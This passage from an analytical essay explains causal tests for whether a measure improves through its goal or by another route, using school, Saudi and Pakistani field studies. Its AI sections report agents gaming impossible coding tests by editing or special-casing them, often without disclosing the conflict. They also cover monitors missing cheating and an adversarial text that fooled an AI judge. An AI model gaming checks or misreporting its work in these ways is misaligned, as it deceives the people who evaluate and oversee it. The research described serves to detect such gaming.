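The programme raises the share of pupils who pass without having learned from 20 to 30 percent, which can't happen under full mediation. The 30 percent in the programme group are all never-takers, pupils who don't learn even with the programme. Without the programme, at most 20 percent of pupils are never-takers who pass, so at least 10 percent of all pupils are never-takers who pass only because of the programme. Never-takers make up 50 percent of pupils, so the programme caused at least 0.10/0.50 = 20 percent of them to pass by a path other than learning.

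The true figure could be higher. If the 20 percent who pass without learning in the other group are all compliers, then no never-taker would pass without the programme, and the programme caused 60 percent of never-takers to pass. The data can't narrow the range further.

The result also depends on monotonicity. Suppose 5 percent of all pupils would have learned without the programme but don't learn with it because it confuses them. These pupils, whom economists call defiers, could account for 5 of the 10 extra points, and the bound would fall to 0.05/0.45, or about 11 percent. With 10 percent defiers, it would fall to zero. When Kwon and Roth apply the test to real data, they calculate how many defiers it would take to bring the bound to zero, much as other analysts calculate how strong a confounder would have to be to explain away a result.

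When the goal has several levels, full mediation implies a limit for each level. The rise in the share of pupils who have both knowledge level *k* and a given score can't exceed the share who moved to level *k* from another level. But we can't observe who moved. If the share of pupils at level 0 falls by 20 percentage points and the share at level 2 rises by 20, one group may have jumped two levels, or one group may have moved from 0 to 1 while another moved from 1 to 2. Kwon and Roth use linear programming to check whether any pattern of movement would satisfy all the limits, and reject full mediation only if none would.

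### Correcting beliefs in Saudi Arabia

Kwon and Roth applied the test to two field experiments to check whether an effect passed entirely through one named variable. Neither experiment involved gaming a measure.

The first study, *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020), recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh. In an anonymous survey, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three-quarters of the men underestimated how many others in their session had agreed. The researchers told a random half of the men the true number. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Among the uninformed men, 23.5 percent chose the service, compared with 32.0 percent of the informed men. When the researchers telephoned three to five months later, 5.8 percent of the uninformed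 men and 16.2 percent of the informed men said their wives had applied for a job outside the home.

The extra applications might have come entirely from the job service, or the information might also have changed how the men felt about their wives working. Bursztyn and colleagues wrote that these two explanations were difficult to separate. In the test, the information corresponds to the lever, signing up to the goal, and applying for a job to the proxy.

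Kwon and Roth used the 284 men who had underestimated support, because learning the truth could plausibly make them more likely to sign up, but not less. If the information worked only through the job service, applications by wives whose husbands had *not* signed them up should have been no more common in the informed group. They were significantly more common (*p* = 0.02). Kwon and Roth estimate that the information affected at least 11 percent of never-takers, the couples in which the husband would not have signed up with or without it. It raised this group's application rate by 11 to 18 percentage points, compared with 12 points for the whole sample. A similar campaign without a job service would therefore probably still have led to some applications.

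The evidence came from looking at sign-ups and applications together. Comparing averages would not have settled the question, because among men who had not overestimated support, sign-ups rose by about 12 points and applications by roughly as much, so each extra sign-up could have led to exactly one application.

The finding is fairly solid for such a small sample. In simulations based on this experiment, the test wrongly rejected full mediation only about 3 percent of the time. The estimated bound stays above zero unless more than 7 percent of the men were defiers, about one for every three compliers. However, the data on applications come from what husbands reported by telephone. If informed men were more willing to mention that their wives had applied, that would also appear in the test as an off-path effect.

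### Therapy for mothers in Pakistan

Baranov, Bhalotra and colleagues (2020), in *Maternal Depression, Women's Empowerment, and Parental Investment*, followed up a trial of psychotherapy involving 903 women in rural Pakistan who had been depressed during pregnancy. The trial randomized 40 local areas, not individual women. Seven years after it ended, the therapy had reduced depression rates by 17 percent and given women more control over money. Baranov and colleagues suggested that household support might explain this greater control, since treated women were more likely to have a grandmother living with them and reported better relationships with their husbands.

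Kwon and Roth first tested each explanation separately, dividing the index of financial empowerment into five bands. They rejected the hypothesis that therapy worked only through a grandmother's presence (*p* = 0.02), and estimated that it moved at least 19 percent of never-takers into a different band by some other route. They also rejected the hypothesis that it worked only through the relationship with the husband, which the women had rated from 1 to 5 (*p* = 0.03). They estimated that therapy moved at least 10 percent of the women whose rating would have been the same with or without it into a different band by some other route. But when they tested both explanations together, the lower bound fell to 7 percent, and they could not reject the hypothesis that therapy worked only through these two routes (*p* = 0.65).

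The evidence about grandmothers is weaker than its *p*-value suggests. With only 40 areas, the test rejected a true hypothesis in about 15 percent of simulations instead of the intended 5 percent. When Kwon and Roth used the grandmother's presence one year after the intervention instead of seven, the result was not significant (*p* = 0.19). Monotonicity is also doubtful, since some grandmothers may have moved in to help a struggling mother and left once she recovered. The estimated bound would fall to zero only if defiers made up at least 11 percent of the women, about one for every two compliers.

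### Off-path effects that the inequalities miss

The combined result in Pakistan doesn't show that household support explains the whole effect. If the inequalities hold, some assignment of responses to individuals fits both the data and full mediation, but the actual responses may be different. Kwon and Roth prove that, given their assumptions, their inequalities use all the information in the data about full mediation. Large off-path effects could therefore exist even if an unlimited sample satisfied the inequalities.

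Compliers can hide such an effect. Suppose 30 percent of pupils, not 20, pass without having learned when there is no programme, and a third of these are compliers. With the programme, the compliers learn long division, so they no longer count as passing without having learned. But drilling gets an equal number of never-takers through the exam. The share of pupils who pass without having learned is therefore 30 percent with or without the programme, and the test detects no effect, even though one never-taker in five passes only because of the drilling.

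An off-path effect that occurs only among compliers is even harder to find, because the test gets all its evidence from people whose goal stays the same. Compliers' goal and proxy change together, so the inequalities can't distinguish a pass that came from learning from one that came from drilling.

This makes it useless for the programme that adds 2 units of knowledge and 6 points of drilling. Suppose pupils' knowledge ranges evenly from 5 to 15 units without the programme and from 7 to 17 with it. Every pupil could then have moved to a different level, so no set of exam scores could lead to a rejection, even though drilling supplies 6 of the 10 points. If an evaluator tried to get around this by sorting pupils into those above and below 10 units, a pupil who went from 6 units to 8 would count as unchanged, and the points gained by learning those 2 units would look like an off-path effect.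 Grouping levels together is safe only if differences within a group don't affect the proxy.

The test is most sensitive to levers that hardly change the goal, which are the ones that should worry an evaluator most. If a programme leaves the distribution of knowledge exactly as it was, monotonicity implies that nobody's knowledge changed, and full mediation implies that the scores at each level of knowledge have the same distribution in both groups. The test would therefore detect pure drilling clearly. It is least sensitive to levers that combine real teaching with drilling.

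### Testing for off-path effects and confounding together

Huber and colleagues test a stronger hypothesis. They compare people who have the same level of the goal and the same background *X*, and ask whether the lever still makes a difference to the proxy. The hypothesis is that it does not:

```
P ⊥ L | G, X
```

This resembles the regression check for full mediation that Kwon and Roth warn against, but Huber and colleagues interpret the result differently. Suppose the lever is as good as random among people with the same background, and it changes the goal for some of them. Huber and colleagues prove that the independence then holds exactly when the lever affects the proxy only through the goal and no unmeasured confounder affects both the goal and the proxy. A pass would also support using the relationship between knowledge and scores to estimate how much a unit of knowledge raises scores,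 which a pass on Kwon and Roth's test doesn't.

To carry out the test, they use machine learning to predict each person's proxy from the goal and background, once with the lever (*μ*₁) and once without it (*μ*₀). They then estimate

```
θ = E[(μ₁ − μ₀)²] + E[μ₁ − μ₀]
```

which is zero if the lever makes no difference to the predictions. They fit the predictions on one part of the sample and test on another, and correct for errors in the predictions. The method doesn't need monotonicity, and it can handle continuous goals, several goals at once and a large number of background variables. It does need people at each level of the goal both with and without the lever, and in this form it looks only at average scores.

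The proof also assumes that separate influences never cancel exactly. In the earlier school example, home support and drilling did cancel, so the regression gave an off-path effect of *d* − *a*·*s* = 6 − 2·3 = 0. Both conditions were false, yet pupils with equal knowledge scored the same in both groups, so the joint test would not have detected a problem. Exact cancellation is unlikely in practice, but near-exact cancellation would be very hard to detect.

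The same formula shows why a rejection doesn't identify which condition failed. Suppose pupils with equal knowledge score 6 points higher if they had the programme. Drilling that added 6 points would produce this gap without any confounder. A programme with no drilling would also produce it if schools gave their weakest pupils extra exam coaching regardless of the programme, and this flattened the slope by 3 points per unit (*s* = −3). The joint test would reject in both cases, although the second programme works entirely through knowledge.

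In simulations where an off-path effect made up 20 percent of the total effect, the joint test detected it only 21 percent of the time with 1,000 people, but 84 percent of the time with 4,000. It detected a moderate confounder about as often, 28 percent of the time with 1,000 people and 74 percent with 4,000.

Huber and colleagues then reanalysed both field experiments, adjusting for background variables that Kwon and Roth had not used:

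| Experiment and mediator | Kwon and Roth, *p* | Joint test, *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia: signing up for the job service | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| Pakistan: grandmother in the home | 0.02 | 0.011 |
| Pakistan: relationship with husband | 0.03 | 0.022 |
| Pakistan: both together | 0.65 | 0.013 |

When both tests reject, the evidence against full mediation comes from Kwon and Roth's test, because confounding between mediator and outcome can't cause it to reject. The joint test adds little, since an off-path effect alone would make it reject.

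The last row is harder to interpret because the two *p*-values are compatible with two explanations. Unmeasured traits such as resilience or social skills might improve both a woman's family relationships and her finances, in which case household support could still explain the whole effect of therapy. Or therapy may have had an off-path effect that the inequalities couldn't detect. These samples, of 375 men and just over 500 women, are also much smaller than any that Huber and colleagues simulated, which makes the accuracy of the joint test's *p*-values less certain.

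### When the measure of the goal contains errors

Measurement error in the goal alone can make both tests reject full mediation. Suppose every pupil who has learned long division passes the exam and nobody else does, so full mediation holds. The programme raises the share who have learned from 30 to 50 percent. The evaluator judges learning by a short interview that misjudges one pupil in ten at random. Without the programme, 3 percent of pupils pass while appearing not to have learned. With it, 5 percent do, because there are more successful learners to misjudge. The inequality fails, and a large enough trial would reject full mediation even though the programme included no drilling.

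Kwon and Roth give a correction for evaluators who know how often the measure is wrong. In the example, the recorded shares are known mixtures of the true ones:

```
passes, recorded as not learned  = 0.9·(passes, not learned) + 0.1·(passes, learned)
passes, recorded as learned      = 0.1·(passes, not learned) + 0.9·(passes, learned)
```

Solving these equations for each group shows that nobody passed without learning, as full mediation requires. An evaluator who doesn't know the error rate can try several plausible ones and check whether the test still rejects full mediation.

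The correction assumes that the errors are unrelated to the programme or the exam result. Drilling can easily break this assumption, and the test then errs in the opposite direction, missing a real off-path effect. In the worked rejection, at least 10 percent of pupils passed only because of drilling. If drilling also helped exactly that 10 percent pass the interview, the evaluator would record them as having learned. The share who pass while appearing not to have learned would drop from 30 percent to 20, the same as without the programme, and the test would find no off-path effect.

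### When nobody randomized the lever

If schools choose whether to adopt the programme, the inequalities can fail even when the programme has no effect. The schools that adopt it may already have had more pupils who pass without having learned, perhaps because their families pay for exam tutors. Kwon and Roth show that the test remains valid if the evaluator can first work out how scores and knowledge would be distributed among comparable pupils with and without the programme. One way is to weight pupils so that the two groups have similar backgrounds, but this works only if the evaluator has measured every relevant difference.

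The problem is easier to solve when schools are offered the programme at random and some decline. The evaluator can then treat the offer, rather than participation, as the action being tested. Under monotonicity, this uses all the information the data contain about full mediation. The offer must affect pupils only through the programme.

Without randomization, the joint test can reject for a third reason, a confounder that affects both the lever and the proxy. In simulations with 1,000 people, a moderate confounder of this kind led to rejection 92 percent of the time. The test does not detect confounders that affect the lever and the goal. When Huber and colleagues simulated one, the test rejected only about 5 percent of the time, as it would with no confounder. So if keen pupils choose the programme and would have learned more than other pupils even without it, their scores can pass the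 joint test even though the programme taught them nothing.

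## Closing one path at a time

An evaluator who can change a lever, not just observe its results, can block one causal path and measure how much the proxy still moves. In the school whose programme teaches 2 units of knowledge and adds 6 points by drilling, scores would still rise by 6 points if the school cancelled the lessons and kept the drilling. They would rise by 4 if it cancelled only the drilling. Neither experiment requires measuring knowledge or assuming why some pupils know more than others. Few schools would stop teaching for an experiment, but AI researchers can run the same agent on an altered task as often as they like.

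### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) closes the path through the goal. It takes programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and alters the tests to contradict the written specification. In one task, the agent must write a function that counts certain integers in a range. The right answer for one input is 2, but the altered test accepts only 3, so an agent can pass only by departing from the specification.

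Each task has two versions. The one-off version changes the expected answer in a single test. The conflicting version keeps the original test and adds a copy that expects a different answer. Each version includes 103 tasks based on contest problems in LiveCodeBench and 349 based on software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. Agents could read and edit the tests, but were instructed not to edit them, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one. They could submit several times and learned which tests had failed.

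A language model wrote the altered tests, so some of them might not have made the task impossible. For the software repairs, the team ran the original human fix and an empty fix against each altered task and dropped the task if either passed. This removed 8.8 percent of the one-off versions and 3.4 percent of the conflicting ones. They couldn't do this for the contest problems, which have no standard solutions. The check also can't exclude every honest pass, because a vague specification might allow the altered answer, and a buggy program might produce it by accident. The conflicting version is safer in this respect, since no ordinary mistake gives two different answers to the same input.

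GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, passed impossible tasks at very different rates depending on the conditions:

| Tasks and conditions | Passed by GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Software repairs, one-off tests | 76% |
| Software repairs, conflicting tests | 54% |
| Software repairs, conflicting tests, looser instructions | 66% |
| Software repairs, conflicting tests, option to stop and ask for help | 9% |
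| Contest problems, one-off tests | 2.9% |
| Contest problems, conflicting tests, loose instructions | 92% |
| Contest problems, conflicting tests, strict instructions | 1% |

The loose instructions told the agent to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. The strict ones added that it should stop if a test was flawed and should not tailor its code just to pass the tests. The wording changed how often GPT-5 cheated but made no significant difference to its performance on the short, unaltered contest problems. The instructions reduced cheating much less on software repairs.

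The option to stop was more effective there. The default instructions told the agent to stop if a test was flawed, but the software kept prompting it for submissions. When agents could end the task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's rate fell from 54 to 9 percent, and the rate for o3, an earlier OpenAI model, fell from 49 to 12 percent. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.

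Zhong and colleagues also blocked off-path routes. Making the tests read-only worked well against Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing them. This still left open other methods, such as recognising a test's input and returning the expected answer, or returning an object that counts as equal to anything. Hiding the tests brought the pass rate on impossible tasks close to zero. The few remaining passes seem to have come mostly from agents that made their programs general enough to accommodate unexpected tests, so a pass on an impossible task isn't always deliberate.

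Hidden tests can measure the goal, but hiding *all* the tests also takes information away from the agents. Scores on the original, solvable tasks fell when agents couldn't see the tests. Some of that drop may have come from agents no longer being able to cheat, and some from honest agents no longer knowing exactly what the program had to do, but the experiment can't separate the two.

Passes on impossible tasks are known to be cheating, so they can also be used to measure how well a detector works. Two Claude models acting as monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on contest problems, but only 42 to 65 percent on software repairs. In one case that a monitor missed, the agent had justified its change as "backward compatibility".

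### What happens when the honest route is open

An agent chooses its route after seeing which routes are available, so GPT-5's 54 percent can't be read as the share of its ordinary passes that are off-path. The school experiment would support that kind of reading, because teachers drill their pupils whether or not anyone cancels the lessons.

Consider two imaginary agents that can each solve 80 percent of ordinary tasks honestly and that each cheat on 54 percent of impossible ones. One cheats only after an honest attempt has failed. The other cheats immediately on any task where it is willing to cheat at all. If willingness to cheat is unrelated to difficulty, their results on ordinary tasks are:

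```
cheats as a last resort:  80% solved  + 0.54 × 20% cheated = 90.8% passed, 12% of passes off-path
cheats immediately:       54% cheated + 0.80 × 46% solved  = 90.8% passed, 59% of passes off-path
```

The two agents match each other on both the ordinary benchmark and the impossible one, but one agent's off-path share is five times the other's. Impossible tasks measure how often an agent goes off-path when the honest route is closed. To find the off-path share when both routes are open, someone has to examine passes on solvable tasks.

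The two quantities can move in opposite directions. Zhong and colleagues found that agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones. They suggest that an agent may need time to understand the code even to cheat on a hard task. In the text games of Roth and colleagues, which agents could win honestly, most models cheated more as the games got harder. Both results make sense if agents prefer the easiest route that works, because an agent then has little reason to cheat on an easy task until someone makes its tests impossible to pass honestly.

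### Models from 2026

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave newer models 20 very small programming tasks, such as checking whether a phrase is a palindrome. Each task had five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. Each model made 120 attempts, under varying pressure and with or without a notice that a human would review its changes. An attempt counted as cheating if the model edited the test file or wrote a program that passed the contradictory test.

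| Model | Attempts with cheating |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 of 120 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 of 120 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 of 120 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 of 120 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 of 120 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 120 |

With correct tests, all seven models could probably solve tasks this simple without cheating, so the off-path share of their passes would be close to zero. The zeros for the Claude models don't carry over to all other impossible tasks either. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) found that Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of the 90 one-off contest problems from *ImpossibleBench* and Opus 5.5 passed 5, though neither passed any of the conflicting ones.

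The high rates also depend on how the agents understood their task. Ozer and Nti told them to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. When they added a sentence giving the specification priority and telling agents to leave a contradictory test failing and report it, none of the seven models cheated in any of the 280 attempts. Without that sentence, some agents may have been resolving an ambiguous request in favour of the tests, which a user might even have wanted. Calling such a pass off-path assumes that the specification is the goal.

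I doubt that ambiguity explains most of it, though.

In 97 percent of the attempts with cheating, the agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning, but only 30 percent of the final reports explained it clearly. Ambiguity alone would not explain this gap. Gemini 3.6 Flash never explained the conflict, while Kimi K3 was the exception and did so in 70 of its 83 cases.

Two other papers from 2026 examined passes on tasks that could be passed without breaking the rules. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) used tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, another benchmark of software repairs. Claude Fable 5 broke the rules in 36 of its 49 passes (73 percent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 71 of 104 (68 percent). Later models from the same companies had far lower rates, at 4 of 36 for Fable 5.1 and 0 of 96 for GPT-6 Astra. The rates also depend heavily on the benchmark. On MCP Atlas, Fable 5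 broke no rules in 295 passes. These figures are not exactly off-path shares, since an agent that broke a rule might have passed without doing so.

*Every Model Cheats* (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges and found cheating in 37.1 percent of all passes. More capable models did not cheat systematically more or less than others. Under the most restrictive instructions, eight models still passed challenges by cheating, and seven began probing the test infrastructure, which they had not done under the ordinary instructions. Discouraging one route around the goal can therefore push an agent towards another, and an evaluator who watches only the first will conclude that the cheating has stopped.

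### Comparing answers of the same length

An evaluator who suspects a particular off-path channel can hold it fixed and see how much of the gain remains. For written answers, evaluators usually suspect length, because reward models and AI judges tend to favour longer answers.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained language models against reward models in three settings. WebGPT consists of general questions with human preferences, Stack of technical questions with preferences based on upvotes, and RLCD of conversations with artificially generated preferences. Training raised the reward in all three, and the answers grew longer. The researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of a word) and compared rewards before and after training within each band:

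```
gain within bands = Σ wₖ·(average reward after − average reward before, in band k)
```

Here *wₖ* is the share of all answers, from before and after training, that fall in band *k*. Dividing this by the overall gain gives the share of the improvement that longer answers do not explain.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
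| Average length after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Overall gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain within bands | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share unrelated to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

Comparing answers of similar length removes almost all of the gain on WebGPT. Much more of the gain remains on Stack, but its answers were already close to the maximum length before training, so lengthening them could add little reward.

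The 2 percent is less exact than it looks, because few WebGPT answers after training were as short as the original model's, and the two models can be compared only in length bands that contain answers from both. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the training with a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, which kept the average answer to 120 tokens. The share of the gain unrelated to length rose to 15.1 percent, but the total gain was much smaller, at 0.20. Length explains most of the improvement in both runs.

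They also tried the reverse experiment, in which the reward depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. This worked about as well as training on the learned reward, as measured by how often AI judges standing in for human raters preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. On WebGPT, the judges preferred them 56 percent of the time after training on length alone and 58 percent after training on the learned reward. On RLCD, the figures were 64 and 63 percent.

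But the length-only training changed more than length. Its WebGPT answers averaged 118 tokens. When the researchers generated eight answers from the original model and kept the longest, the average was 141 tokens, yet the judges preferred these only 48 percent of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the original model discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to lengthen its answers by describing things more fully. If so, some of the effect attributed to length came from useful content.

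### Setting the length difference to zero

A regression can hold length fixed without sorting answers into bands. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied one to a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The proxy is the win rate, the average probability that the judge prefers the model's answer. For model *m*, baseline *b* and instruction *x*, the regression predicts this probability as

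```
logistic[ (θₘ − θ_b)  +  φ·tanh((lengthₘ − length_b)/s)  +  (ψₘ − ψ_b)·γₓ ]
```

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50 percent. The θ terms represent the two models' general quality, and γ*ₓ* is the difficulty of the instruction. The ψ terms allow that difficulty to affect the models differently. In the middle term, which accounts for length, *s* is the standard deviation of the length differences, φ is the weight the judge appears to give to length, and tanh makes each further increase in length matter less. To get the length-controlled win rate, the analyst fits the whole formula, deletes the middle term and averages the predictions over all instructions.

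For example, if two models are equally good and φ is 1, the length term is tanh(1) = 0.76 on an instruction where the first model's answer is one standard deviation longer. The first model's predicted chance of winning is then 68 percent, compared with 50 percent when the length term is deleted.

Dubois and colleagues call the effect through length "indirect" and the remaining effect, which they want to keep, "direct". In the school example, the indirect effect was the wanted one because the mediator was the goal. Here the mediator is length, so the indirect effect is the suspected off-path effect. The method estimates something close to a controlled direct effect, with the length difference held at zero.

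To see how easily a model could game the win rate, the researchers asked the same models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. Depending on the request, the baseline model's win rate ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 percent before length control, but only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent after it. Across the models tested, the typical variation fell from about 25 percent of the win rate to 10 percent. The ranking of models also came closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers, with the correlation rising from 0.94 to 0.98. The evidence for that improvement is weaker (*p* = 0.07), and Arena voters may also prefer long answers.

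The weight φ comes from comparing instructions on which a model's answers were relatively long with those on which they were relatively short. The estimate is wrong if the short answers are worse for some other reason, just as mediation analysis is wrong when something unmeasured affects both mediator and outcome. Dubois and colleagues deliberately created such a case. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7 percent. Because nearly all the short answers lost, the regression attributed the losses to their length and predicted a win rate of 25.9 percent at equal length. Adding a penalty that keeps φ small reduced this to 12.2 percent, still more than three times the raw rate.

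An alternative to the regression splits the instructions into two groups, those where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and those where it is shorter, and averages the model's win rates on the two. The same trick raised this score by 40.8 points, compared with 8.5 for the regression with the penalty. The groups have equal weight, so if one contains only a few selected answers, those answers count for half of the score.

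### Useful length, and channels nobody fixed

Training can lengthen answers in more than one way:

```
training → better content → score
training → better content → longer answer → score
training → padding → longer answer → score
```

Holding length fixed closes the last two paths together. If a fuller explanation takes more words and a judge rewards the extra length, the score rose because the goal improved, but length control still removes the gain. The length-controlled score can therefore understate real progress. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people want to compare models as if their answers had the same length.

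Shortening answers during training gives some idea of how much of their length is useful. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that made answers about 30 percent shorter than ordinary training did. Two earlier methods, which build length into the reward, kept only 68 to 76 percent of the quality gain. The paper's own method kept 98 to 102 percent. It uses the quality reward alone to decide which answers to reinforce, then reinforces the shorter of those answers more strongly. So most of the extra length was unnecessary, but the two earlier methods removed useful material along with the padding.

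That conclusion depends on how they measured quality. In two of their three benchmarks, an AI judge compared answers, and such judges may favor longer answers even when they are no better. On the third, which tests how precisely a model follows instructions, ordinary training made both models worse. One model's score fell from 53 to 40, while its creative writing score rose from 48 to 81. Some of the measured quality that the earlier methods lost may already have been off-path.

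Length control can also fail because it leaves every other channel open. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted one fixed text, crafted to fool the judge and unrelated to any of the instructions, as the answer to all 805. Its raw win rate was 76.9 percent. After length control it was 86.5 percent, far above the 57.5 percent of the best verified model at the time. The correction raised the score because the text was short, and the regression adjusted its win rate to an estimate of what it would have been at equal length.

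This result means that a high score after length control is not evidence that the remaining gain is on-path. Gain within length bands isn't such evidence either, because it could come from lists, confident phrasing or flattery as easily as from better answers. Length control can still be useful for comparing models whose developers aren't attacking the judge.

### Training on edited answers

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by editing answers. In ordinary preference data, the better of two answers may also be longer, tidier and more polite, so researchers can't tell which difference led to the preference. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, had a stronger model improve an answer while changing as little as possible, then trained a language model to prefer the revision. The resulting pairs had more words in common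 than pairs of separately written answers.

Some edits changed more than the error. In one example, the original answer gives the number of Parisian restaurants in a table as two. The revision corrects this to three but also adds a remark about Paris's status as a culinary capital. A model trained on this pair could learn to count correctly, to add such remarks, or both.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses edited pairs to train the proxy itself, a reward model. A language model first lists the attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites answers to improve or damage one attribute at a time. The reward model learns to prefer the better version of each answer, which teaches it to respond to changes in the goal.

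To train the reward model to ignore everything else, the researchers attach two answers to an unrelated question and label the pair a tie. Neither answer helps with the new question, so differences in length, layout or tone should not affect the reward. They do the same with pairs in which one answer is an edited version of the other. If an edit made an answer both clearer and longer, the tie trains the reward model not to reward the extra length by itself.

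The advantage over length control is that nobody has to name the off-path features in advance, though a language model still has to list the on-path ones. If its list omits tact, the reward model can learn about tact only from the original preference data, which contain accidental correlations. The editing model may also be biased. If it also makes an answer more confident whenever it edits for accuracy, the preference pairs will teach the reward model to favor confidence, and the ties may only partly correct this.

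On RewardBench, which checks whether reward models prefer the better of two answers, the method raised average accuracy by up to 5.4 percentage points, with larger gains on safety (13.2) and reasoning (7.2). Accuracy on a fixed set of answers doesn't show how a reward model will behave once an optimizer searches for its weaknesses. Srivastava and colleagues therefore also used the resulting reward model to choose the best of *n* answers, and it kept its advantage over other reward models as *n* increased. This test is more relevant because a larger *n* gives rare flaws more chances to affect which answer is chosen.

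Researchers can also try to train a reward model to separate on-path from off-path features without edited answers. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, divide the model's internal representation of an answer into two parts and compute the reward from only one. Training removes from the other part anything that helps predict which answer people preferred. They report that the resulting rewards depend less on length and flattery. But if people in the training data usually preferred longer answers, length helps predict their preferences, and the preference labels alone cannot show that the reward should ignore it. An edited pair can show this if the edit changed only what it was meant to change.

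## Checking whether the proxy still depends on the goal in the same way

Blocking a path or holding length fixed deals only with off-path channels that someone has thought of. An evaluator who doesn't suspect a particular channel can check more generally whether pupils with the same knowledge still get the same scores as before the programme. If they do, the programme, whatever it consists of, has probably raised scores by raising knowledge. If they now score 6 points higher, something other than knowledge has probably helped them.

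Invariance means that the proxy has the same distribution at any given level of the goal, whatever the setting:

```
Pr(P | G = g, setting e) = Pr(P | G = g, setting f)
for every level g of the goal and every pair of settings e and f
```

A setting can be a period (before or after the programme began), a place, or a level of use, such as one hour of the programme a week rather than three. When there are only two settings, one with the lever and one without, the condition is essentially the one Huber and colleagues test.

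Full mediation means that, at any fixed level of knowledge, the programme would make no difference to any individual pupil's score. Invariance compares different pupils with the same knowledge, so either can hold without the other. Suppose half the pupils at some level of knowledge would score 50 without the programme and the other half 56. If the programme's exam advice helps the first half and confuses the second, so that they swap scores, full mediation is false but the distribution of scores at that level is unchanged. A confounder can make invariance fail even when the programme works entirely through knowledge. Full mediation in a pilot school also doesn't guarantee invariance elsewhere, as in the earlier example of the leaked exam answers.

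### From autonomy to super-exogeneity

Economists faced this problem long before reward models existed. In 1944 Trygve Haavelmo called a relation autonomous if it continues to hold when other parts of the system change. He gave the example of a driver on a flat road, who can learn exactly how a car's speed depends on the throttle without knowing anything about engines. That knowledge is useless once a mechanic alters the engine. Robert Lucas applied a similar argument to government policy in 1976. Relations that economists had estimated under one policy might not hold under a new one, because people change their behaviour in response. For example, if low unemployment has coincided with high inflation in the past, a government that raises inflation on purpose may get no extra jobs, because workers and firms come to expect the higher prices.

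In 1983, Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard turned the idea into a testable condition they called super-exogeneity. For the school, the condition has two parts. An analyst must be able to estimate how scores depend on knowledge without modelling how pupils came by their knowledge, and that relation must stay the same when something changes how pupils acquire knowledge. To test the second part, the analyst looks for occasions when the distribution of knowledge shifted and checks whether the relation between knowledge and scores shifted too. A constant relation is good evidence if the shifts in knowledge were large, but much weaker evidence if knowledge hardly changed.

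Psychologists ask a similar question when they test for measurement invariance across groups of people. For example, do people with the same level of anxiety get the same score on the French and German versions of a questionnaire? Psychologists usually compare slopes first, then intercepts, then how widely scores scatter. In the school example, drilling that adds 6 points to everyone's score changes the intercept but not the slope, while leaked answers flatten the slope. Psychologists often have no separate measure of the trait, so they infer it from the same questions and have to assume that at least some of those questions still relate to it as before. If drilling raised the score on every question just as extra knowledge would, they would mistake its effect for more knowledge.

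### Searching for relations that hold in every setting

Invariance can also help an analyst find what a proxy depends on. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start with an outcome, a list of variables that might directly affect it, and data from several settings. They assume that the outcome is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus random error, and that the weights and the distribution of the error are the same in every setting. The settings can differ in any other way, and the analyst doesn't need to know which variables each one disturbed, as long as none acted directly on the outcome.

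The faster of their two versions works like this:

1. Choose a subset of the candidate variables (the empty set counts) and fit one regression of the outcome on that subset, using the data from all settings.
2. Compute the residuals, the part of each outcome that the regression doesn't predict. Compare their mean and variance in each setting with those in the other settings, correcting for the number of comparisons. Reject the subset if either differs significantly.
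3. Repeat this for every possible subset.
4. Report only the variables that appear in every surviving subset.
5. For each variable's effect, combine the confidence intervals from all surviving subsets.

Suppose that scores equal 30 points, plus 2 per unit of knowledge, plus 1 per hour of exam drilling, and that drilling varies among pupils independently of what they know. The analyst has data from three kinds of school:

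| Setting | Average knowledge | Average hours of drilling | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary schools | 10 | 2 | 52 |
| Schools with extra teaching | 12 | 2 | 56 |
| Schools with the programme | 12 | 8 | 62 |

The empty set fails because average scores differ. Knowledge alone fails because pupils in the programme score 6 points more than equally knowledgeable pupils elsewhere. Drilling alone fails because pupils with extra teaching score 4 points more than equally drilled pupils in ordinary schools. Only knowledge and drilling together pass, so the procedure returns both.

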